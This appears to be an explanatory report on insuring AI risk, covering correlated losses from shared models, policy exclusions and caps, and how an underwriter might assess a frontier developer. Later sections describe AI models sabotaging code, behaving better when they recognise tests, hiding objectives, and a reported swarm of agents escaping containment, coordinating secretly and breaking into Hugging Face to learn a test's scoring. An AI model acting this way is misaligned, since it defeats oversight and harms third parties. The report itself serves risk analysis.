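Suppose first that the claims are independent, so that one customer's claim makes nobody else's more likely. The insurer will then have about ten claims in a typical year, and rarely twice as many. Its one-in-200-year loss is $19 million, meaning that there is at most a 0.5% chance that a year's claims will total more than that.

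Now suppose that half of the expected loss comes from a defect in a model that many customers share. Each policy has only a 0.5% chance of a claim of its own, but there is also a 1% chance each year that the defect causes claims on 500 policies at once:

> 1,000 × 0.5% × $1 million + 1% × 500 × $1 million = $10 million

In 99 years out of 100, this insurer has about five claims and does better than the first one. But its one-in-200-year loss is about $500 million, because the defect has more than a one-in-200 chance of occurring in any given year.

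Selling more policies would not help an insurer withstand a defect that hits half its customers. The one-in-200-year loss would stay at about 50 times the expected loss however many policies the insurer sold. If the policies were independent, that loss would fall from 1.9 times the expected loss with 1,000 policies to about 1.3 times with 10,000.

Somebody has to provide the capital for that bad year and will want a return on it. Assume that the insurer must be able to survive a one-in-200-year loss, and that investors want 10% a year on the capital this requires beyond the expected loss. Before expenses, the insurer has to collect:

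> independent claims: $10 million + 10% × ($19 million − $10 million) = $10.9 million
>
> shared defect: $10 million + 10% × ($500 million − $10 million) = $59 million

That is $10,900 per policy in the first case and $59,000 in the second, although no customer is more likely to claim. In Trout and colleagues' premium formula, the difference would appear as the accumulation loading. The airline's calculation in an earlier section used a 10% loading, while this portfolio would need about 440%.

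The result also depends heavily on the annual chance of the defect, which nobody knows. If that chance were 0.4% instead of 1%, the one-in-200-year loss would drop to about $13 million, even though the insurer would still have a one-in-250 chance each year of losing $500 million. An insurer that looked only at the one-in-200-year loss would hold far too little capital. Tests like Munich Re's could help establish each customer's own 0.5% risk, but they reveal little about the chance that hundreds of customers fail together.

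### How many customers share a model?

Trout and colleagues report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of businesses' use of foundation models. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 88%, with 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. These estimates are based partly on a survey of about 500 American decision-makers. Tully, Redfern and their colleagues work for Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, so their ranking of the three companies deserves more caution than the combined share.

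Market share can understate how many policyholders one failure would reach, because many companies use several models. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* cites a panel of about 1,000 companies, of which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. A fault at OpenAI could therefore reach most of an insurer's customers even if OpenAI had only 27% of the market. The number with a claim would also depend on how they use the model, since a company that uses it to summarise meetings has much less to lose than one that lets it pay refunds.

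Customers may not know they share a model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026), which is about insurers' own software, points out that switching vendors doesn't reduce the exposure if both vendors use the same underlying model. The same applies when an airline replaces one chatbot supplier with another. An insurer could ask each applicant which model its product runs on, as Testudo already does, but Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks the concentration across the market.

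Insurers could also measure how often chatbots fail together. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* suggests comparing a shared component with separately trained alternatives while keeping everything else the same. An AI insurer could adapt this by asking several customers' chatbots the same questions. If two chatbots each get 5% of answers wrong and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 0.25% of the questions. If both are wrong on 4%, most of their errors probably have a common source. The insurer would still have to guess how often a new defect will appear.

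### Defects, outages, attacks, rulings and interacting agents

A **shared defect** makes many products worse while they keep running. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. A similar update could make refund chatbots pay any customer who insisted they were owed money. Many developers keep a second provider's model ready as a backup, according to Trout and colleagues, but a backup doesn't help until somebody notices the defect in the first model.

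In an **outage**, the product stops and everyone notices. Backups are more useful here, provided they don't depend on the same data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. Cyber insurers have modelled cloud outages for years, and the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024, which cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, is a recent example of a similar failure. Trout and colleagues add that model providers cannot yet match the large cloud companies' record of staying online. Insurers that use the same model to read claim documents might also all have to delay payments.

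A **common attack** exploits a weakness that many systems share. Researchers have demonstrated instructions that spread from agent to agent and prompts that defeat the safeguards of many models. They also found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Using several providers gives little protection against an attack that works on all of them. So far, researchers have found most of these weaknesses before criminals used them at scale, and developers can often repair a shared weakness for everyone with one update. Trout and colleagues think that the rapid replacement of AI software prevents hidden faults from building up for decades, as happened with toxic substances.

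A **court ruling** can raise the cost of claims without any change in the technology. If an appeal court decided that companies were strictly liable for whatever their chatbots said, every insurer with chatbot customers would face more and larger claims, whichever models those customers used. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. Widely accepted safety standards might reduce this risk by giving courts a settled idea of reasonable care, but a certificate showing that a company met them would rarely decide a negligence case by itself.

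**Interacting agents** can cause losses even if each one works as designed. Two companies' purchasing agents might react to each other's bids and drive up a price, much as trading algorithms have caused sudden crashes in financial markets. Trout and colleagues describe a small case from 2023. Users persuaded Microsoft's Bing Chat to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts in web searches, which made the persona easier to trigger. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most 50 people worldwide study such failures full-time.

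None of these has yet produced a major insured loss from AI. Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but they expect this to change quickly as companies rely more on agents. AIUC has an interest in that forecast, and some people in the industry consider its warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). The CrowdStrike outage is better evidence than either side's opinion because it shows that one supplier's mistake can disrupt thousands of companies on the same day.

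### Limits and caps

Insurers' simplest defence is a low limit. If the invented insurer cut its limit from $1 million to $500,000, the shared defect would cost it $250 million instead of $500 million. But its policies would be no better diversified. Its expected loss would also halve, so it would still need as much capital per dollar of expected loss, and its customers would have only half their losses covered.

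Most policies also cap the total that one customer can claim in a year. Aggregation clauses state when several claims count as one loss, which can determine whether the insurer pays. Suppose the airline's faulty update leads to 6,250 false promises of $800 each, or $5 million in all. Its policy has a deductible of $10,000 per loss and a limit of $3 million. The insurer pays nothing if each promise is a separate loss, because none exceeds the deductible, but it pays $3 million if they all count as one loss.

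To decide whether losses count as one event, courts have traditionally looked at whether they happened at the same time and place, which doesn't help much with software. After the attacks on the World Trade Center, billions of dollars depended on whether the two plane crashes were one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies state which shared factor makes several losses count as one, for example by specifying whether similar hallucinations caused by one bad dataset are a single loss.

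These clauses apply to one customer at a time, so 500 customers could still each claim their full limit. To control the total, the insurer would need a cap across all its policies, for example $50 million for any one failure at a model provider, divided among the customers affected. The table uses the same assumptions about capital as before.

| Portfolio | Expected loss | One-in-200-year loss | Price per policy |
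|---|---|---|---|
| Independent claims | $10 million | $19 million | $10,900 |
| Half the expected loss comes from a shared defect | $10 million | About $500 million | $59,000 |
| Shared defect, with payments for it capped at $50 million | $5.5 million | About $55 million | About $10,500 |
| Shared defect excluded | $5 million | $12 million | $5,700 |

The cap brings the price back to roughly that of the independent portfolio, but each of the 500 customers would receive only $100,000 for a $1 million loss. A customer also couldn't know in advance how much it would get, because that would depend on how many others had claims.

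Munich Re's performance guarantees have milder controls. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the premium rises with the volume of use, each guarantee has its own limit, and regular reports let Munich Re spot a cluster of failures early. The reports are most useful when accuracy declines slowly, and would arrive too late if a bad update harmed 500 customers in an afternoon.

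### Excluding the model provider's failures

The cheapest policy in the table excludes the shared defect. Trout and colleagues recommend this approach for now, and would exclude the model's hallucinations, outages and systemic defects. Each customer in the example would then bear a 0.5% chance a year of an uninsured $1 million loss, and could rarely pass that loss on to the provider. According to Leung and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud promise to compensate customers for certain claims, mainly over intellectual property, but providers will not accept open-ended liability for whatever their customers build.

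An insurer that relies on the exclusion has to find out where the fault arose. Suppose an airline's chatbot promises a discount that doesn't exist. The model may have invented the discount, but the chatbot may also have taken it from an out-of-date page on the airline's website, learned it from inaccurate examples the airline used to adapt the model, or followed an instruction to keep customers happy. Only an invention by the model would be a failure by the model provider.

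To tell these apart, the claims adjuster needs a log of the customer's question, the airline's instructions to the chatbot, the documents it retrieved and the exact model version. The adjuster can first check whether the false discount was in one of the documents. If it wasn't, the adjuster can put the question to the model without the airline's instructions or data and see whether it offers the same discount.

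Even with a good log, it may be unclear who caused the loss. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so the adjuster would have to repeat the test. If the provider's model on its own made the false promise in 2 of 100 attempts, and the airline's version made it in 20, both companies contributed to the loss. The provider may also have retired that version of the model before the adjuster can test it. If hidden instructions on someone else's web page misled the agent, the page may have changed or disappeared.

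The outcome then depends on the policy's wording. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* advises policyholders to study the words that link AI to the loss. For example, the standard American exclusion for generative AI excludes injury and damage "arising out of, or attributable to" it, according to National Law Review. If an exclusion for model failures used the same phrase and a court read it broadly, the insurer might refuse the whole claim because the model played some part. A narrower wording could require the model to be the main cause, which would be fairer to the airline and harder for the insurer to prove.

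Trout and colleagues call the exclusion effectively unenforceable unless insurers require customers to keep such records. They accept that few claims will be large enough to justify a full investigation. Tracing the origin of an $800 promise, for example, could cost thousands of dollars. If customers' claims came from a shared defect, an insurer could investigate the model once and use the result for all 500 claims, but it would still need each customer's logs, because each customer had given the model different instructions and data.

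A broad exclusion would also remove much of the hallucination cover that the specialists advertise. An insurer could avoid this by excluding only failures that affect many of the provider's customers at once. The airline would then be covered for an isolated false promise but not for one caused by a faulty update. Trout and colleagues mention such exclusions for large-scale outages. To apply one to hallucinations, the insurer would have to show that claims from different customers had the same cause, which again requires logs.

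Bloomberg Law reports that certain AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. This restriction limits the insurer's exposure. The insurer also knows which model each customer depends on, so it can add up its exposure to each provider. But if a provider automatically replaced the model, the customer might lose its cover without having done anything.

### Berliner's criteria

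In 1982 Berliner set out eight criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk, and others have since applied them to cyberattacks, terrorism, pandemics and climate change. Leung and colleagues condense the criteria to six and apply them to AI, with very different results for hallucinations and for the failure of a widely used model.

| Criterion | Hallucination | Failure of a shared model |
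|---|---|---|
| Losses happen at random | Met | Met |
| The insurer can estimate their probability and size | Met | Partly met |
| Losses are independent of one another | Met | Not met |
| The largest possible loss is bounded | Met | Not met |
| The premium is acceptable to both sides | Met | Not met |
| The policyholder does not cause the loss on purpose, and moral hazard is low | Met | Met |

The two columns can overlap. Leung and colleagues treat hallucinations as independent because each company uses a model in its own way. But a shared model can fail by hallucinating more after an update, and then the claims are no longer independent. An insurer can cover hallucinations profitably for years and discover only after such an update that many of its policies are exposed to the same failure.

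The claim that the loss is unbounded applies to the market as a whole, where the number of companies using a model keeps growing. A single insurer's loss cannot exceed the sum of its limits, which is $1 billion in the invented portfolio. Leung and colleagues argue that a premium based on the largest correlated loss would exceed anything customers would plausibly pay. Whether it would depends on how much capital the insurer must hold and what that capital costs. The $59,000 premium in the example is 5.9% of the limit. A few customers with no alternative might accept that, but most would probably prefer a policy with an exclusion at a tenth of the price.

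### Mapping 55 threats to 26 products

Leung and colleagues also examined which AI risks insurers say they cover. They listed 55 threats, taken mostly from public catalogues of AI security risks, and 26 insurance items: 14 products or endorsements that expressly cover AI, six older types of policy, and six sets of exclusions. Their evidence came from insurers' websites and press releases, regulatory filings and the trade press. They recorded a position as silent if only one press report supported it.

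Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, silent, excluded or without a public position. They used AI models to help find sources and check consistency, but made the final decisions themselves. They discussed disagreements and chose the more cautious code when they could not agree.

Of the 461 combinations with a public position, they found 243 (53%) covered, 127 (28%) silent and 91 (20%) excluded. The other 969 had no public position, often because the product had nothing to do with the threat.

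These percentages are a poor guide to what a customer could collect. The researchers counted hallucinations as covered if a website named them, without seeing the policy, so they call their figure for covered combinations an upper limit. The counts also depend on how finely the researchers divided the threats. Ten of the 55 threats concern add-on skills for agents, and several of those overlap with other entries. W. R. Berkley's broad exclusion accounts for 39 of the 91 excluded combinations. Verisk's standard forms account for only three because the researchers counted only threats that the published wording directly captures. A broader reading of those forms would add many more.

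On the map, eight products claim to cover hallucinations, but none covers the accumulated losses from a shared model's failure, though AIUC's policy, Apollo's and ordinary cyber insurance might pay an individual customer's share. Leung and colleagues place this risk outside conventional private insurance, along with two others: agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world, and companies that lie about their use of AI. Of the three, only a shared model's failure is a new problem for insurance, because customers can redesign the agents and insurers have never covered deliberate lies.

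Cover also doesn't seem to match how often incidents occur. Leung and colleagues cite a companion paper, *Coverage Without Casualties?*, which matched the same threats to 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, for which the paper found no incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent type. But a gradual loss of accuracy rarely makes the news, so companies may have lost money from drift without any public report.

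Leung and colleagues expect insurers to respond to shared-model risk first with separate caps and exclusions for failures at model providers, or with experiments in which companies insure themselves or one another. They think larger pools and state cover would come later, once there is more loss data. They say they would be proved wrong if a serious failure at a model provider caused losses for many insurers' customers without much disruption to the insurance market.

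## What would an underwriter need to know about a frontier developer?

If insurers exclude a shared model's failures from their customers' policies, the obvious alternative is to insure the model's developer. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the most capable general-purpose models, have looked for such cover and found little.

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, according to Asianet Newsable. That is six times Munich Re's highest limit, but a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors whose books it had pirated. Insurers were wary of "nuclear verdicts", which are unprecedented damages awards against young technology companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* said OpenAI was considering paying claims out of its roughly $60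 billion in investor funds instead. A year later, Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, said in the Hindustan Times story that the biggest developers would buy and could afford billions of dollars of cover, but that no such cover exists.

In the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, might lack the "capacity or expertise" to insure a catastrophic AI incident, National Law Review reported. Capacity means the money to pay claims, and expertise means the ability to judge the risk. The warning is weak evidence that insurers lack expertise, because companies commonly list a wide range of risks when they go public, as the finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies have more reason to exaggerate a risk than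 to leave it out, because shareholders can sue over an omission but can hardly sue over an exaggeration.

Anthropic could also carry much of the risk itself. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its share sale and a private placement in November raised another $107.3 billion, part of it for existing shareholders. But it owes $70.7 billion for computing power and other commitments in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). So Anthropic could cover a $10 billion loss but probably not one of several hundred billion. If a developer insures itself, there is also no outsider with money at stake to check its safeguards.

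### Three routes to catastrophe

To price liability cover for a developer, an underwriter has to estimate both the chance of a catastrophe and the chance that a court would hold the developer liable for it. The chance of liability depends partly on Section 230, a 1996 American law that largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. Moody's Analytics thinks the law may protect AI companies less, because their models help create the content.

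Suppose a group wants to make a biological or chemical weapon and asks a model for help. The underwriter could break the risk into four estimates, here with invented figures. Twenty groups a year make a serious attempt to use the model, 5% of them get past its safeguards, 1% of those succeed because of the model's help, and 10% of the successful attacks cost more than $10 billion:

> 20 × 5% × 1% × 10% = 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 a year

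There is some evidence for the first two terms. Anthropic disclosed in September that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The attempts it missed are harder to count. To estimate them, an underwriter could ask testers to make disguised attempts. If Anthropic's monitors caught 90% of those and 45 real attempts, the simplest estimate would be 50 real attempts, five of which got through. But groups capable of building a weapon are probably better than average at hiding their purpose.

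The third term, how often a model's help determines whether an attack succeeds, is the hardest to estimate. Nobody can test it by letting people build a weapon, so experts have to judge from partial exercises. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considers both the total risk from its models and the risk they add given that other developers' models exist, according to the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). An insurer would care about the added risk too, because Anthropic could argue in court that the attackers would have succeeded with a competitor's model. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors could have asked for an external review of the assessment but had not.

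Underwriters have more evidence about large cyberattacks, because attackers already use AI and some of them get caught. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, in September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 targets. The group, which Anthropic described as sponsored by the Chinese state, succeeded in a small number of cases. An underwriter would want to know how many more intrusions the group managed because it had Claude, and how much damage it could do with a newer model. The largest losses would come from an attack on software that thousands of companies share, which makes accumulation (many policyholders claiming for the same event) a concern as well as AI.

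EconoFact points out that it may be hard to prove a model took part in a cyberattack, because the malicious software that reaches a victim doesn't necessarily show who or what wrote it. That uncertainty lowers the insurer's expected claims, but it also makes past attacks less informative. Anthropic's Risk Report would not provide the missing information, since it doesn't include cyberattacks among its main threats. thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own but thinks Anthropic should cover them anyway.

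In the last route, which needs no criminal, a model might pursue a goal its operators did not intend and resist their attempts to stop it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that such systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The underwriter would have to estimate how often models exceed their authority, what they could reach when they do, and how quickly somebody would stop them.

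Anthropic has found models sabotaging code and manipulating information in controlled tests, and several developers have disclosed real incidents since July 2026. These show that models exceed their authority fairly often, but none caused a loss of billions of dollars, so they are little evidence of how far a model could get against determined opposition. The risk also starts before a developer sells anything, because a misbehaving model could introduce weaknesses into its successors. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research.

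### What ordinary AI underwriters can already do

Many of the specialists' skills apply to a frontier developer, though often to only part of the problem.

**Test design** carries over best to cyberattacks. Testers can build a copy of a company's network and measure how far a model gets in attacking it, much as AIUC's testers try to make a refund agent exceed its authority. For biological weapons, they would need scientists who can recognise when a model's help is dangerous, and these scientists would see material that the developer and the government want to keep secret. An insurance agency that tests customer-service chatbots is unlikely to employ such scientists.

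**Auditing controls** is more transferable. NDTV Profit reports Anthropic's warning that people could get around its classifiers and monitoring systems or disable them by accident, and that these systems could become outdated. An auditor can check whether the classifiers are on, who may switch them off and whether anyone would notice, without first working out how dangerous the model is. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see whether even an ordinary customer's claimed controls exist, and that cyber insurers never built the means to verify such claims in the roughly 20 years their market took to mature.

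A frontier developer is an easier customer in one respect, because it runs its own models and can record what they do. These records help with **incident forensics**, the work of establishing what went wrong. An airline's insurer might wait weeks for a model provider's logs, whereas a frontier developer already has its own. The auditor would have to make sure that the models could not alter those logs, since Anthropic's models, for example, write much of the company's code.

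**Policy wording** matters even more for a $10 billion policy than for a $10 million one. Bloomberg Law reports that some AI policies exclude "black-box" systems, which the customer can't explain. Anthropic concedes that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", so an insurer could use this exclusion to refuse almost any claim from a frontier developer. Insurers also commonly exclude acts of war. If a state-sponsored group used a model to shut down a power grid, the parties might argue for years over whether this was an act of war. An underwriter could settle much of this in advance by naming the events covered and saying who decides whether one has occurred.

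### Error rates, claims and payouts

An underwriter can estimate a fraud detector's error rate from 2,000 trials, but could not realistically run enough trials to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a developer's models have ten billion conversations a year, and the insurer wants the annual chance that any of them leads to a catastrophe to be below 1 in 1,000. The chance per conversation must then be below 1 in 10 trillion. To be 95% confident of that from testing alone, the insurer would need about 30 trillion test conversations without a failure, equal to 3,000 years of the developer's conversations.

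Claims history is no better. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement resulted from how the company had obtained books, so an underwriter can infer nothing from it about a biological attack. Near misses are the best substitute. Aviation investigators study incidents in which nobody died, and an insurer could study cases where a model escaped a test environment or a criminal got past a model's safeguards. The insurer would still have to guess how many near misses there are for each disaster.

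A policy limit makes the size of the payout easier to estimate. Courts would decide the damages after a catastrophe, but with a limit of $10 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether the damage totals $50 billion or $5 trillion. To estimate the payout, the underwriter therefore needs only the probability that the developer's liability reaches $10 billion and the chances of smaller losses, and can leave estimates of losses above the limit to whoever bears them.

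### Attackers, new models and tests that models recognise

People trying to beat a fraud detector make many small attempts, so its insurer soon sees whether they are succeeding. A group planning a large attack can quietly probe a model's safeguards, wait until it finds a weakness, and choose where to attack. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic checks customers' identities more thoroughly on some access channels than on others. Suppose, hypothetically, that safeguards stop 99% of misuse on a strict channel carrying 95% of traffic, and 60% on a lax channel carrying the rest. The average across all traffic is 97%, but attackers who know about the lax channel will use it, and 40% will get through. The underwriter should therefore test the weakest channel rather than rely on the average.

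New models change the risk faster than an annual policy allows for. Anthropic released new models on 22 September, 28 September and 9 November 2026. Within eight weeks, an underwriter who priced a one-year policy in mid-September would have been insuring three sets of models it had never tested. On 2 November, in an amendment to its share prospectus, the company warned that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). If AI does speed up Anthropic's research that much, even quarterly tests may be too infrequent.

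An insurer could cover only the models it has tested and require notice of each new one. But the developer would then have no cover for a new model until the insurer finished testing it, unless testing could start before release. Underwriters of chatbots rarely need access before release, because they can test the product their customer already uses. A frontier underwriter also needs early access because a model can cause harm while the developer is still training or testing it. Anthropic has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, according to thezvi. These evaluators could see unreleased models, but Anthropic would have to agree to share their findings with an insurer, which might then raise the premium.

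Test results may mislead even an underwriter with full access, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In a draft prospectus reviewed by Reuters, Anthropic conceded that models' potential awareness of its evaluations "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Nolan reports a related warning that models have become better at concealing their objectives and that Anthropic's ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result".

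In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in one real task in 1,000, but it recognises 95% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see it misbehave on average once in 20,000 tests, and they would have a 61% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 10,000 tests. Running a million tests would give them a precise estimate of how often the model misbehaves in tests, but they still couldn't tell whether it misbehaves at the same rate in real tasks or 20 times as often.

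Insurers of ordinary performance guarantees check whether tests are reliable by comparing the results with what happens in use. A frontier underwriter could do the same by having auditors examine a random sample of real tasks. If the model misbehaved 20 times as often in the sample as in the tests, the underwriter would know that the tests were unreliable. This works only for misbehaviour that auditors can recognise and that is common enough to appear in a sample, so a model that misbehaved only when one rare opportunity arose would pass both the tests and the audit.

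### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. The agents exploited previously unknown software flaws to escape the networks meant to contain them. The Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called it the most severe event the company had seen.

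METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated independently and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. It also reported that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

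The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, four days after that disclosure, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

If an underwriter had audited OpenAI in early July, the audit would probably have missed the software flaws, since they were not yet known. An auditor with a checklist could have confirmed that the test environment was isolated and given it a good mark, but a better auditor would have asked what would happen if the isolation failed.

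The auditor could test this with a drill, having a harmless program contact an outside computer from inside the test environment and measuring how long OpenAI's staff take to notice. They took a week to trace a real attack to their own agents, so a drill could well have shown that they were too slow. The auditor could also have asked for proof that agents in separate tests could not communicate. If the message board was already in use, searching the logs for messages between agents might have found it.

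Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that OpenAI's agents had broken into a government health data portal in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has apologised for breaches of Australian government websites. If the company kept records of its agents' outside connections, an auditor reviewing them in early July might have found the June break-in.

The auditor should also ask whether an agent could raise its score by doing something the testers would never allow. In an ordinary test, a higher score means a better product, but an agent that gains by learning how the scorer works has a reason to look outside the test. Asking about this might have led OpenAI to protect the scorer or watch for agents searching for it, though it would not have told the underwriter that 700 agents would join in.

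The audit could therefore have justified conditions such as faster detection, separation between agents and a second barrier around the test environment. An insurer could reasonably have refused cover until OpenAI met them. But the policy might still not have covered the break-in. If it covered only a declared model used for its declared purpose, the insurer could argue that attacking another company during a test fell outside that purpose. To cover this risk, an underwriter would have to include training and testing explicitly.

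After OpenAI's disclosure, other companies searched their own systems. Anthropic found that its agents had broken out of an environment it had believed was isolated, and Google and Meta reported similar cases. A developer may have no recorded incidents because it hasn't looked for them. Anthropic's Risk Report, for instance, covers events only up to 15 July, before these searches began.

An underwriter would need to know how often a frontier developer's incidents turn into very large losses, as well as how often incidents occur. Reuters counted more than 15 OpenAI-related incidents disclosed within two months, or about 90 a year at that rate, which would normally be enough for an underwriter to work with. If one incident in a thousand led to a $10 billion loss, such a loss would occur about once every 11 years. If one in a million did, it would occur about once every 11,000 years.

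### Pricing a $10 billion loss

An optimist would reply that insurers can quote a price without claims data. They can describe the ways a catastrophe might happen, ask experts to estimate the probability of each step, and adjust the result for the quality of the developer's safeguards. The biological weapons calculation above is a simple version of this method. The underwriter has to state assumptions that others can dispute, and can revise one term without starting again when new evidence arrives.

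The method also works well for comparing developers. If one developer's safeguards let through 5% of serious attempts and another's let through 10%, the second should pay about twice as much for that part of the risk, even if nobody knows how many groups will try. The specialists' skills in testing and auditing could support this comparison.

But the premium also depends on the overall level of risk, and small errors in each step produce a large error in the result. Suppose each of the four estimates in the biological weapons example could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent. The result could then be off by a factor of about nine in either direction, so the underwriter's 1 in 1,000 could be anywhere from about 1 in 110 to 1 in 9,000.

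The table shows how that uncertainty affects the price of a policy that pays $10 billion if a catastrophe occurs. The third column uses the same 20% margin as the airline's policy. The last column assumes instead that investors set aside the full $10 billion and want a 10% annual return on it, so the premium is $1 billion plus the expected loss.

| Yearly probability | Expected loss | Premium with a 20% margin | Premium if investors set aside $10 billion |
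|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 million | $125 million | $1.10 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $12.5 million | $1.01 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $1.25 million | $1.00 billion |

The premium in the third column varies a hundredfold. An insurer that charged $12.5 million when the true probability was 1 in 100 would collect an eighth of its expected loss, and it might not find out for decades that it had charged too little.

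The probability hardly matters in the last column, because almost all of the premium pays for the investors' capital. This helps the optimist in one way, since an underwriter could quote about $1 billion without knowing whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Anthropic could afford that. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the premium would be about 1.5% of a year's revenue at that rate. But a developer that believed the risk was 1 in 1,000 would be paying $1 billion a year for an expected payout of $10 million, and would probably rather keep the money and carry the risk.

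Real insurers would charge something in between, because the capital behind an AI policy can also back policies against hurricanes and earthquakes. If the AI policy required only $1 billion of additional capital, investors would need a return of about $100 million a year. The premium would then be roughly $200 million if the probability of a claim were 1 in 100, $110 million if it were 1 in 1,000, and $101 million if it were 1 in 10,000. The probability again affects the premium, but mainly if it is as high as 1 in 100.

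The underwriter's choice of probability matters more for safety than these premiums suggest. Suppose a safeguard costs the developer $20 million a year and halves the risk. At 1 in 100, the safeguard reduces the expected loss by $50 million, so an insurer could offer a discount large enough to pay for it. At 1 in 1,000, the reduction is only $5 million, so a discount based on expected loss would not cover the cost. An underwriter who chose the wrong probability would encourage too much spending on safeguards or, more worryingly, too little.

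Experts can supply a probability, but their estimates may differ by more than the table's full range. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Hindustan Times. Spread evenly over ten years, that is slightly more than 1% a year. Extinction would leave nobody to make a claim, but an underwriter who accepted his figure would have to assume that $10 billion losses are even more likely, and so use a probability above the table's top row. An applicant's own senior staff don't usually estimate a higher risk than an insurer might, but that doesn't make the estimate accurate, and an underwriter has no past extinctions to test Hubinger's forecasts against.

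If the underwriter gives equal weight to the experts who favour each row, the average expected loss is $37 million. About 90% of that comes from the experts who say 1 in 100, so the price depends mostly on how much weight the underwriter gives them. Ten years without a catastrophe would reduce the expected loss only to $35 million, because even if those experts were right, there would be a 90% chance of no loss in that time.

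## How have insurers handled catastrophes with little loss history?

American insurers first sold policies against nuclear accidents in 1957, when they had no commercial claims to learn from. Trout, who works at AIUC, cites nuclear power as a case in which insurers successfully priced a rare catastrophe, but the people who set the first prices were much less sure that they had got them right. Trout's appendix of case studies also covers cyber incidents, terrorism and pandemics.

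### How insurers learned about reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies, which soon asked insurers for cover of $50 million to $100 million. Butler's *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, an insider's account from 1959, describes a $5 million policy as large at the time. All the world's liability insurers together could probably have offered no more than $20 million on a single risk.

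American insurers got their technical knowledge of nuclear power from the government. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear programme, appointed a study group of insurance executives, showed them its installations and told them what it knew. The group concluded that insurers would have to pool their money. In spring 1956 the insurers set up two pools, one for shareholder-owned companies and one for mutuals, which belong to their policyholders. By 1959 the pools had 246 members and could offer $60 million of liability cover per reactor, about 30% of it from reinsurers.

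According to Butler, the pools sold their first policy in March 1957, six months before the Price-Anderson Act became law. That timing doesn't fit Trout's account, in which the pools were the insurers' side of a bargain with Congress, and Congress passed the Act to limit the nuclear industry's liability. But Congress had been holding hearings on government cover since 1956, so insurers had some reason to expect the government to bear the largest losses.

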